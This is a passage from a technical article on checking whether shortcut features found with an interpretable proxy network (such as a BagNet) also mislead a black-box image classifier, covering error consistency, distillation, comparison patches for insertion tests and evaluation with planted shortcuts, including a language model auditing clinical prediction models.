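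The correlation of 0.69 probably overstates how many shortcuts the models share, because every model saw the same twenty images per class. If one of these images is mislabelled, nearly every model will be marked wrong on it. Wang and colleagues found many such cases in the 15.7% of classes where models did worse with the cue present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the highest-ranked images, many of which show a car as prominently as its wheel. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images with strong cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with weak cues. An otter on land may also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing water.

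A second experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer of about the same size. The researchers edited the region around each of the 5,000 features in three ways: turning it grey to remove colour, blurring it to remove texture, or cutting it into small squares and rotating them to disrupt shape. The resulting accuracy losses in the two networks had a correlation of 0.724. The networks agreed least on the rotated squares, where the transformer often lost almost no accuracy while the ResNet lost a good deal. A ResNet proxy may therefore identify the right object but be wrong about which aspect of it a transformer uses. Seven in eight features were genuine, so this experiment, like Brendel and Bethge's, mainly tests features that the networks ought to share.

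### Photographs with the cue but not the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked for photographs that contain a spurious feature without the object it goes with. The researchers also began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in which they identified 322 spurious features across 233 ImageNet classes. The network associated bird feeders with hummingbirds, graffiti with freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves with koalas. The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of these features, and two people checked that the object was absent.

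They scored each model by how well its class probability separates these photographs from real pictures of the class, measured by the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect). The table gives the average over the 100 features for some of the models.

| Model | Training images | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (source of the features) | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.748 |
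| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.851 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ViT-L, pretrained with CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

The features misled every model to some extent, including the transformers, but they had the largest effect on the network in which the researchers had found them. The driving study had the same pattern. A shortcut's effect in the black box is therefore likely to be smaller than the proxy's scores suggest, even when both models have learned it.

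Architecture was a poor predictor of how similar two models were. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored almost the same as the transformer, while ResNet-101, from the same family, did much worse. Training data made a clear difference. The same transformer improved from 0.850 to 0.917 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Neuhaus and colleagues note that ImageNet-21k has a separate class for bird feeders, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds.

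However, the way they chose the photographs favours agreement between models. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers (the source network and three ordinary convolutional networks) had already assigned it to the absent object's class. This excluded any feature that misled only the source network. The results therefore show that some shortcuts are shared across very different models, but not what fraction of a proxy's shortcuts the average black box shares. The evidence is somewhat stronger for transformers, because none of the four classifiers was a transformer.

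CLIP learns to match images with their descriptions. Zero-shot CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. In Wang's study, zero-shot CLIP models had the weakest correlations with the other models, and did better on images without the usual cues than their accuracy on images with those cues would predict. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet using CLIP's internal features.

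A proxy trained only on the task's own images is less reliable when the black box builds on a large pretrained model. The black box may learn some of the same shortcuts when it is fine-tuned on those images, but it may also have kept others from pretraining data that the auditor has never seen.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The training data may not completely determine which shortcuts a network learns, so two copies trained in the same way could learn different ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard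 deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of these networks gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and on 51% of images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Disagreement was higher on ObjectNet partly because the networks make more mistakes there, and two wrong answers can differ. But overall accuracy on ObjectNet also differed between the networks by more than randomly distributed errors would explain (p = 0.002).

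These results are also indirect, because sensitivity to pixelation isn't a shortcut. The same researchers found more direct evidence in language models. They trained five copies of BERT from scratch and, for tasks that required it, fine-tuned each copy 20 times with different seeds. The resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, although the training procedure was otherwise the same.

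D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which using an irrelevant feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Their example is the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. The doctor may have known something about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignores the ink can't be as accurate as one that uses it. Any well-trained network will therefore tend to learn the shortcut.

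This distinction helps reconcile the two bodies of evidence. A proxy and a black box should usually share a shortcut that adds information to the genuine features. If the genuine features are enough on their own, training does little to favour one solution over another, and whether a network also uses the shortcut may depend on the seed or the architecture. The driving task probably includes both cases. A nearby car is easy to recognise without the windows behind it, but a car that fills only 2% of a small picture may not be.

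An auditor can train several proxies with different seeds to get some idea of whether a candidate shortcut is an accident of training. If only one of five BagNets gives a curb a high score, its reliance on the curb is probably such an accident, and there is less reason to expect the same shortcut in the black box. A curb that all five score highly is a better candidate, although the five BagNets share an architecture and therefore its limitations.

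### Measuring agreement before testing patches

The auditor can also check how closely the proxy matches this black box, because both networks will classify any image. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measure *error consistency*, the extent to which two classifiers are right and wrong on the same images more often than expected by chance.

If the classifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make their errors independently, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

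$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed share, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when both classifiers are accurate. In the driving study, the black box was right on 97.48% of test images and the proxy on 96.95%, so independent errors would give 94.6% agreement. With no errors in common, they would still agree on 94.4% of images, and $\kappa$ would be −0.03. If the proxy shared half of the black box's errors, agreement would rise only to about 97%, but $\kappa$ would be 0.44. Reporting only the 97% agreement would make the proxy seem far closer to the black box than it was.

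Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks make very similar errors. On 160 images reduced to outlines, the highest error consistency was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain, but only 0.331 between people. This is encouraging for an auditor whose proxy and black box are both convolutional, but the comparison included no transformers.

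A high value doesn't prove that two networks use the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues compare such networks to two sorting algorithms that return the same list through different steps. A proxy and a black box might both fail on a street scene just because it is dark. A low value is more informative, since networks that rely on the same misleading features should often be misled by the same images.

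For a shortcut that causes false alarms, the auditor should calculate $\kappa$ on car-free images alone. The driving study's published results don't allow this, because the host set, by its published definition, leaves out images that both networks got wrong. Before any pasting, the black box was wrong on 10% of the host images and the proxy on 37%, so the two must have given different answers on 47%. A shared shortcut would have shown up in the images that were left out, so the 47% doesn't establish that the networks agree poorly. Calculating $\kappa$ would require knowing how many images were left out.

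Accurate networks also make few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues used outlines, silhouettes and other unusual pictures partly for this reason, and an auditor could use darkened or cropped street scenes. If the black box returns numerical scores, the auditor can correlate them with the proxy's scores on car-free images instead of comparing errors. Pictures with cars would raise the correlation merely because both networks can recognise cars.

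A test closer to the eventual one would paste in a random sample of patches with low, medium and high proxy scores and measure how well the change in the proxy's output predicts the change in the black box's. This needs extra queries, but it checks whether the two models respond to the same local content, which overall agreement can't show.

### Shortcuts that a patch-based proxy misses

A BagNet cannot represent shortcuts that depend on position, such as a curb that matters only in the oncoming lane, even if it agrees closely with the black box on most images. It also cannot recognise a shape that is visible only across several patches. With 17-pixel patches, it might respond to the corners of a building but not to the outline of the whole street. Larger patches would capture some of these shapes but locate other shortcuts less precisely.

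A cue that covers the whole image can be hard to find because no single patch stands out. Suppose that pictures with cars come mostly from a camera with a slight blue tint, and that the tint adds 0.5 to the "car" score of each of the 198 patches. The BagNet averages the patch scores, so the image's score also rises by 0.5. A single patch would need an extra score of 99 to have the same effect. The proxy has learned the shortcut, but choosing the top 1% of scores is unlikely to find it. Pasting a tinted patch elsewhere in the same picture wouldn't reveal it either, since the tint is already everywhere.

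A BagNet can also miss features that matter only in combination. Brendel and Bethge's masking experiment suggests that such interactions are more common in deeper networks, so what the proxy misses probably matters more when the black box is a deeper network.

An auditor can look for shortcuts the proxy has missed by comparing the two networks' errors. If the black box wrongly answers "car" and the proxy correctly answers "no-car", whatever misled the black box did not affect the proxy enough to change its answer. In the driving study, this happened on 10% of host images. An auditor can collect such images, look for something they have in common, and edit it directly, for example by changing the colour balance or mirroring the picture. Rosenzweig and colleagues also mention invertible networks as a different kind of readable proxy, which might expose weaknesses that a BagNet can't.

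### Training the proxy on the black box's answers

The teacher-student training that Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest is called *distillation*. The auditor first submits the training images to the black box and then trains the proxy to reproduce its outputs. If $p$ is the black box's probability of "car" for an image and $r$ is the proxy's, a common training objective is to minimise

$$L=-p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r).$$

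Ordinary training uses the same formula with the true label, 0 or 1, in place of $p$.

Suppose two street images contain no cars, but the black box gives a 0.30 probability of a car to the one with large windows and 0.01 to the other. Both are labeled "no-car", so a proxy trained on labels learns to push both scores down. A distilled proxy is trained to reproduce the difference, and giving the windows a higher score is one way to do it. Distillation could therefore reveal a shortcut that the black box learned by chance and a separately trained proxy would lack.

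Training a student to imitate the black box requires numerical outputs. In the driving study, the black box's answers differed from the true labels on only 2.5% of test images, and probably on a smaller share of its training images. If it returned only class labels, the student's training set would be almost the same as one with the true labels. The auditor could obtain more useful examples by submitting unusual or edited images, where the black box makes more mistakes.

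Distillation doesn't give the proxy any new abilities, though. A distilled BagNet might imitate the black box's response to a curb in the oncoming lane by giving a high score to some other patch that often appears in the same pictures. The closer imitation would then produce a false candidate for a shortcut in the black box. Brendel and Bethge mention a similar limit in earlier work on decision trees, which improved when trained on a neural network's predictions but remained far behind neural networks on datasets like ImageNet.

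Research on attacks gives some support for a closer link between the proxy and the black box. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that attackers often craft misleading images on a substitute network and then use them successfully against a black box. But attackers can optimise the pixels until the image works, so their success may not carry over to ordinary patches. To test distillation, an auditor could train one BagNet on the labels and another on the black box's scores, take the same number of candidate patches from each, and compare the patches' flip rates in the same host images. Repeating this with several seeds would show whether any difference exceeds the variation between two BagNets trained the same way.

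## Which comparisons separate a patch's content from the effect of the edit

Pasting a piece of curb into a street picture also creates four new edges, hides whatever was there before and may put an odd colour in the middle of the road. If the black box then outputs "car", any of these changes could be the reason. To attribute the flip to the curb, an auditor has to know how often pasting in a patch without a curb also flips the output. That reference rate depends heavily on the comparison patch. In the driving study, it ranged from about 5 to about 12 flips in 198 positions.

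### How a harmless patch can flip the answer

The most obvious side effect of the edit is the new border around the patch, which could change the network's output by itself. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects from one photograph into another and recorded how the outputs of object detectors changed. They suggest that the abrupt edges around a pasted object may be unlike any edges in the training images. Cars also have many straight edges, so a driving network might treat the patch's four straight edges as weak evidence for "car".

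The patch also hides part of the picture, which may have been evidence for the right answer. In the invented street scene that introduced the BagNet, the sky's score of −3 helped keep the image score at −0.50. Covering the sky with a grey square that scores 0 raises the image score by 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, to +0.25, so the answer becomes "car" even though the square contains no evidence for a car.

Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across 29 images in small steps and compared an object detector's boxes around the original objects before and after. At 20.6% of positions, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below one half. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the changes therefore involved a partly hidden object, but some affected objects that the pasted one did not touch.

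A patch's colour or flatness can also push a network towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out parts of brain scans and found that a vision transformer's predictions shifted towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when they avoided masking the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. If plain squares similarly push a driving network towards "car", almost any patch will look like a shortcut.

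Position, texture and the host image also affect how often a patch flips the network's decision. The driving network was most sensitive to edits in the oncoming lane, so a patch tested mainly there would cause many flips whatever it showed. A network might also respond to any detailed piece of street, and almost any edit will flip the decision on a host image whose score is already close to the threshold.

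### The unedited image

The simplest comparison is with the picture before the edit, which holds the scene fixed and excludes errors the network was already making. For this reason, Casper and colleagues subtracted the unpatched rate from the patched rate in their copy-and-paste study on ImageNet. The same subtraction in the driving study gives a difference of 10 percentage points.

All the side effects of the edit remain in that figure, because the unedited picture has no pasted border and nothing hidden. The subtraction also becomes unnecessary once the auditor pastes a comparison patch into the same host images. If the error rate is $e$ before editing, $c$ with the candidate and $r$ with the comparison patch, then

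$$(c-e)-(r-e)=c-r.$$

Unedited pictures are more useful for checking whether an effect also occurs without editing. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed objects from photographs and filled the holes with plausible content generated by an inpainting network. Removing cars made a segmentation network worse at outlining sidewalks. They also compared unedited photographs, and one network's score for sidewalks was 0.67 on 258 photographs with cars and 0.40 on 149 without. Editing can't explain that gap, but streets without cars may differ in other ways, such as being more rural. Removing cars from a photograph keeps the rest of the street the same, but the edit itself could affect the score.

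In their test of classifiers, Shetty's team avoided part of this problem by editing both of the pictures they compared. A classifier that recognises keyboards should give a higher keyboard score to a desk with the monitor removed than to the same desk with the keyboard removed. Both pictures contain an inpainted area, so the presence of inpainting alone cannot explain the difference. In 34% of cases, averaged over object classes, the score for an object fell further when some other object was removed than when the object itself was. The inpainted areas still differ in size and position, which are easier to keep the same with pasted squares.

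### Plain squares and shuffled pixels

A mean-coloured patch has the same size, position and average colour as the candidate patch, so it hides the same part of the picture. A pixel-shuffled patch also keeps the candidate's full set of colours. Neither keeps the shapes inside the candidate. If the candidate flips the network's answer much more often than either control, hidden content, average colour, position and a host image already near the decision threshold cannot fully explain the difference. The comparison controls less well for the patch's border, because changing the pixels also changes the contrast there.

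Neither patch is neutral. Shuffling produces a fine speckle not found in real street scenes, and an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that noise can change an answer. In it, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When they blanked out everything except the cat, the detector correctly answered "cat", but when they filled the area outside its box with random noise, it answered "dog".

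Of the driving study's two artificial patches, the mean-coloured squares caused about one and a half times as many flips as the shuffled ones, although both had the same average colour and covered the same places. The difference must come from the variation between pixels. A smooth square may look slightly like a car door, or a speckled one slightly like foliage. The two results therefore give a range for the effect of a meaningless square.

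Noise with the statistics of natural images would be a closer match. In photographs, coarse patterns have more contrast than fine ones, roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes how to generate such "1/f noise" by choosing random phases, dividing the amplitudes by the frequency and converting the result back into pixels. The study places cut-out objects on backgrounds of this noise, plain black and plain white. For a patch test, an auditor could keep the candidate patch's amplitudes and randomise only the phases, which preserves the contrast at each scale but breaks up the shapes.

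If the black box returns numerical scores, the auditor can also try to correct for the effect of the square. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only these scores. It fits a linear transformation that gives masked pictures the same class as the originals. For a network with a single "car" score, this means rescaling the score and adding a constant. The auditor should fit the correction on comparison patches and then apply it to the candidates, because fitting it on the candidates would cancel the effect being tested.

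The artificial patches in the driving study could also be used to test the effect of removing a candidate patch. One of the 198 positions is the candidate's original location, so pasting a shuffled copy there overwrites the candidate. If the black box wrongly called the host image "car" before editing, its output after this edit would show whether the error depended on the patch. Rosenzweig and colleagues report only totals over all positions.

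### Random patches and the proxy's ranking

For the random patches in the driving study, Rosenzweig and colleagues used only images that contained both a candidate and a patch from around the median of the proxy's scores. Host image, positions, patch size, camera and weather are therefore the same for both. Both kinds of patch add a border, hide something and show ordinary street content. (The COVID-19 marker swaps used random patches of equal size for the same reason.)

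The random patches differ from the candidates in the proxy's score, so the comparison tests whether patches near the top of the proxy's ranking mislead the black box more than patches from the middle. If they don't, the proxy doesn't help in choosing patches. A test comparing the top with the bottom would have been easier to pass, because the proxy counts the lowest-scoring patches as strong evidence against a car.

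The table expresses each comparison patch's flips as a share of the candidates' flips.

| Comparison patch | Black box, by mean | Black box, by median | Proxy, by mean | Proxy, by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58% | 41% | 16% | 4% |
| Mean-coloured | 39% | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| Pixels shuffled | 26% | 7% | 18% | 4% |

The bottom two rows support the researchers' claim that edges and other artefacts explain the smaller part of the effect on the black box, especially when the effect is measured by the median. But in the top row, only 42% of the mean flips are specific to the patches selected using the proxy.

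Both statements hold because they refer to different kinds of content. Shuffling a picture of a curb removes both the curb and everything else that makes the patch look like part of a street, whereas a random patch still looks like part of a street. Subtracting the mean-coloured patches' 39% from the random patches' 58% suggests that about 19% of the candidates' flips come from ordinary street texture. Rosenzweig's team attribute most of the effect to the "semantics of the patch", which is right if the phrase covers any recognisable street content, but not if it means only the features that made the proxy pick these patches.

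These percentages depend partly on how much the score must rise in each host image to flip the answer. Suppose candidates always raise the score by 1.0 and random patches by 0.6. In images that need a rise of 0.5, both flip the answer every time, so none of the effect appears specific to the candidates. In images that need 0.8, only the candidates flip it, so all of the effect appears specific to them. Comparing scores instead of flips would give a difference of 0.4 in both cases. The 42% therefore describes these 96 images and may not hold for others.

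The random patches may also contain shortcuts that the black box learned but the proxy did not. Flips caused by these shortcuts would raise the reference rate, so the comparison would understate how much of the candidates' effect comes from shortcuts. An auditor can check whether the most successful random patches have anything in common.

### The edit can matter more in one network than in another

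An auditor can't rely on another study to estimate how much of a change in a network's output comes from the edit itself, even if that study used the same architecture. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as "bird" and "insect". Some backgrounds came from the object's own class and others from a random class. Both versions have rough edges and small traces of the old background, so comparing a model's results on the two measures the effect of the background's class.

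| Network | Original pictures | New background, same class | New background, random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Comparing only the original pictures with the random backgrounds, the two networks look almost equally dependent on backgrounds, with losses of 19.9 and 20.7 percentage points. But the first network had already lost 13.9 points when the new background came from the right class, so only 6.0 points are due to misleading backgrounds. For the second network, these figures are 6.4 and 14.3. The edit accounts for about 70% of the loss in one network and 31% in the other. (Some of this may be due to losing the particular scene, since even a background from the right class replaces it.)

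Xiao and colleagues also found that the shape of an edit can reveal the correct label. A network they had trained on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of pictures correctly when shown only the background, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the missing region, which gives a hint about the object. In the driving study, all patches were 17 pixels wide, so size cannot explain why candidate patches did better than random ones.

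### Matching colour and edge strength

Candidates and random patches can differ in simple ways that have little to do with what they show. In the driving study, the candidates often contained edges, whereas many of the random patches probably showed plain road or sky. The 42% might therefore partly reflect the network's general sensitivity to strong edges.

To test whether colour and contrast explain the candidates' advantage over random patches, the auditor could pair each candidate with a car-free patch that has a similar average colour and edge strength but a middling proxy score. Edge strength can be measured as the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The study did not include such patches. If they had flipped the answer at 19 positions per image, close to the candidates' 20.59, the proxy would have identified little beyond colour and contrast. If they had flipped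 it at only 12, like the random patches, colour and contrast would not explain the advantage.

Matching patches too closely can also hide a real effect. A patch with the same colours and edges, taken from the same roadside, may well show another piece of curb, so the comparison would also contain the suspected shortcut. Someone has to look at the matched patches and exclude those that show the same object.

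Even a well-matched patch may not show which part of its content matters. Casper and colleagues describe patches that make their network misclassify redbones as vizslas, another breed of dog. The patches share brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible. Changing one attribute at a time would narrow it down, for example by turning the grass grey without changing the animal.

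They also found patches that made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants. The patches showed African elephants, which a filter meant to exclude the target class had failed to remove. Such a patch could pass every comparison described so far and still not be a shortcut, because it resembles the real object.

### Softening the border

Blending the edges of a pasted patch tests whether the flips depend on a sharp border. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), a study of artificial training images for object detectors, reports that seemingly subtle border artefacts substantially reduced the detectors' performance. The researchers then made several versions of each scene, changing only the type of blending. Training on all versions improved average precision, a standard measure of detection, by 8 points over training without blending.

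An auditor can use the same design for testing. If a curb patch flips the answer whether its border is sharp, blurred or colour-matched, no particular kind of border is likely to be the cause. If it flips the answer only with a sharp border, the border is at least part of the explanation.

Blending also changes the patch, especially if it is small. Softening two pixels on each side of a 17-pixel square leaves 13 × 13 = 169 of its 289 pixels untouched, or 58%. Gradient-domain blending, one of the methods described in *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026), keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels but makes the patch continuous with its surroundings. This can shift the patch's colours, so if it misleads the network because it is dark and shiny, blending might remove the shortcut. The comparison patch therefore needs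 the same blending as the candidate.

The same source also lists mismatches in lighting direction, shadows, scale and perspective as problems with pasted objects. Copying within one photograph, as in the driving study, doesn't solve all of these. For example, a trash can copied from far down the road will be too small when pasted into the foreground.

### The same patch in other pictures

A patch may work in one photograph only because that photograph was already close to the threshold. Pasting the same patch into many other photographs tests for this, but Rosenzweig and colleagues did not do so.

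Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background did this for only 52% of the objects that were not insects. An auditor who searches for a host image in which a patch works will therefore usually overestimate how well the patch works in other images.

A patch's surroundings can also change how a network classifies it. When Rosenfeld and colleagues copied a cow to another place in the same picture, a detector labelled the copy's foot "remote" when it was near a television. Testing a patch in several host images helps to reveal such effects. However, new hosts reintroduce differences in light and colour between patch and host, so the comparison patch should come from the same photograph as the candidate and be pasted into the same hosts.

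### Patches cut from the true class

The other comparisons measure how often a patch flips the answer when it lacks the suspected feature. A patch cut from a real car shows how often genuine evidence of the same size flips it. Without this upper reference, it is hard to tell whether the candidates' flip rate of 10.4% is high or low. If pieces of real cars flipped the answer at 12% of positions, a trash can would be almost as strong a cue as a piece of a car, but if they flipped it at 60%, the trash can would be a weak cue. The driving study did not include this test.

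Even a network that had learned the intended task perfectly might not answer "car" for an image with one car patch added, because the patch covers only 1.8% of the image and the dataset requires 2% for "car". An empty street with one such patch would belong to neither class. The edited image would count as "car" only if the host already contained at least 31 car pixels, and a "no-car" image may contain up to 48.

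Patches made from real photographs of the target class can have surprisingly little effect on ImageNet networks. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds, each covering about one sixteenth of the image. Whole photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave that class an average probability of 0.0024, and patches cut from the middle of such photographs gave it 0.0018. If all 1,000 classes were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.001.

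In the later copy-and-paste study, 10.4% of the target-class patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, compared with 6.9% of the misleading ones. The target-class patches performed much better here partly because Casper and colleagues chose classes that the network easily confuses and used larger patches (about 15% of the picture). They also screened the target-class patches as strictly as the misleading ones and kept only the most effective. Comparing screened candidates with unscreened target-class patches would have made the candidates look much stronger. An auditor who keeps the best tenth of the candidates should therefore keep the best tenth of the car patches too.

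The 6.9% is not a fair target for a proxy because the search used the tested network's own internal activations to find promising patches. Someone who can only query the black box would probably find fewer patches that work.

### What each comparison excludes

No single comparison rules out every rival explanation, so a candidate has to beat several comparison patches. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of comparisons if they confirm a candidate only when it beats every one of these patches at the 5% level. A candidate that is no better than one of the patches would have to beat that patch by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

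| Comparison | Explanations it excludes | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited image | Errors the network already made | All side effects of the edit |
| Mean-coloured patch | Covered content, average colour, position, host near the threshold; border in part | Natural texture, edge strength |
| Pixel-shuffled patch | As for the mean-coloured patch, plus the full set of colours | Natural texture, shapes of any kind |
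| Random patch from the same image | Presence of a border, covered content, position, host near the threshold, street texture in general | Unusual colour, strong edges |
| Patch matched on colour and edge strength | As for the random patch, plus colour and edge strength | Resemblance to the real object |
| Same patch in other host images | One host near the threshold, a chance combination of patch and scene | Border, covered content, colour, texture |
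| Blended border | Sharp edges around the patch | Covered content, position, texture, host near the threshold |
| Patch cut from the true class | None; shows how many flips genuine evidence causes | All of them |

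## How validation performs when the true shortcuts are known

An auditor of a real network never learns whether the final answer was right, so experimenters test the validation by planting the shortcut themselves. They train one network on data with the shortcut and another on clean data, run the same validation on both, and repeat this with many pairs. They count a *miss* when the validation doesn't find the planted shortcut in a network that learned it, and a *false alarm* when it reports the shortcut in a clean network.

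These are invented results for 40 pairs.

| | Test confirms the shortcut | Test does not confirm it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the planted shortcut | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Clean network | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The miss rate is 6 ÷ 40 = 15%, and the false-alarm rate is 4 ÷ 40 = 10%.

Confirmations are also less reliable when fewer of the candidates are real shortcuts. Suppose an auditor tests 200 candidates this way. If 100 are real, the test confirms 85 of them and 10 harmless patches, so 89% of the confirmations are right. If only 20 are real, it confirms 17 of them and 18 harmless patches, so just over half of the confirmations are wrong.

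Tests on clean networks reveal false alarms that a significance level doesn't account for, such as those caused by a badly chosen comparison patch. Tests on networks with a planted shortcut reveal misses, whose rate a significance level doesn't limit.

### Checking that a network learned the shortcut

A network might not learn a shortcut that experimenters put in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested for this in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They paired each of five target sounds with another sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the accompanying sound and another on target clips without it.

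A shortcut counts as learned only if the classifier trained with it does significantly worse on test clips without the accompanying sound. The table gives each classifier's recall, averaged over the target class and all other clips.

| Target and accompanying sound | Shortcut-trained, sound present | Shortcut-trained, sound absent | Clean-trained, sound present | Clean-trained, sound absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
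| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The dog classifier did no worse without clocks (p = 0.433), so there is no sign that it learned the shortcut. If the researchers had assumed it did, they would have wrongly counted a miss when clocks did not appear in their method's output. But the test set has only about 50 clips per class, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

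Another weakness of the check is that the clips with and without the accompanying sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier to classify. On bird clips, the shortcut-trained classifier did 17.6 points better when there was wind, but the clean-trained classifier also did 8.3 points better, even though it was trained on bird clips without wind. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 9.3 points. For applause, the same correction increases the difference from 7.5 to 17.3 points. The published criterion doesn't include this correction.

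The method under test only needs to query the classifier. It masks short segments of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's output, has six audio-language models describe those segments, and uses a language model to summarise the descriptions for each class. It named the accompanying sound for three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which might lead a person to the wind but doesn't name it.

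Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms on the six classifiers without a learned shortcut. Six classifiers are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that raises false alarms 39% of the time would still get all six right about 5% of the time. The scoring was also lenient, since a clean classifier passed if the method named its target sound, whatever else it named. For the clean applause classifier, the method also produced "beep" and "explosion", and neither counted as a false alarm.

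### When an insertion test supplies the right answer

Some experimenters use an insertion test to decide which networks have learned the planted shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for a signal that they have linked to class $j$ in training:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat y(x_{\text{signal}})=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

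Here $\hat y(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image without the signal, and $x_{\text{signal}}$ is the same image with the signal added, so the score is a flip rate. A network with a score above 0.85 counts as having the shortcut, and one with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counts as clean.

This works well for evaluating other methods, but it can't show how often insertion tests are wrong, because the right answers themselves come from an insertion test. It also shows only that a network is susceptible to a shortcut, not that it relies on the shortcut in ordinary images. It leaves out every network scoring between 0.1 and 0.85, where mistakes are most likely. The black box in the driving study would fall in this range if its 10.4% flip rate is treated as roughly equivalent to the score.

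Even deliberately planted features can have moderate flip rates. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Four were small pasted pictures, and each worked in at least 92% of validation images. Another four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, and worked only 31% to 43% of the time. An auditor who knew exactly what to test, but required success in at least half of the images, would have missed all four ordinary objects.

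### Planted flaws in clinical prediction models

The most complete count of both kinds of error comes from a study of tabular data, not images. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. The models used 25 clinical variables to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. From each model, the researchers made three flawed copies by adding a function to its output:

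$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the clean model's log odds. In one copy, $\delta$ lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients. In another, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and in the third it added a sudden jump, for example at a certain age. Nobody had to check whether a model had learned its flaw, because the flaw was part of the model.

GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and query the models, but it wasn't given their weights or told which ones were flawed. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted flaws.

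The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs are only as informative as 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script the researchers wrote to detect these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

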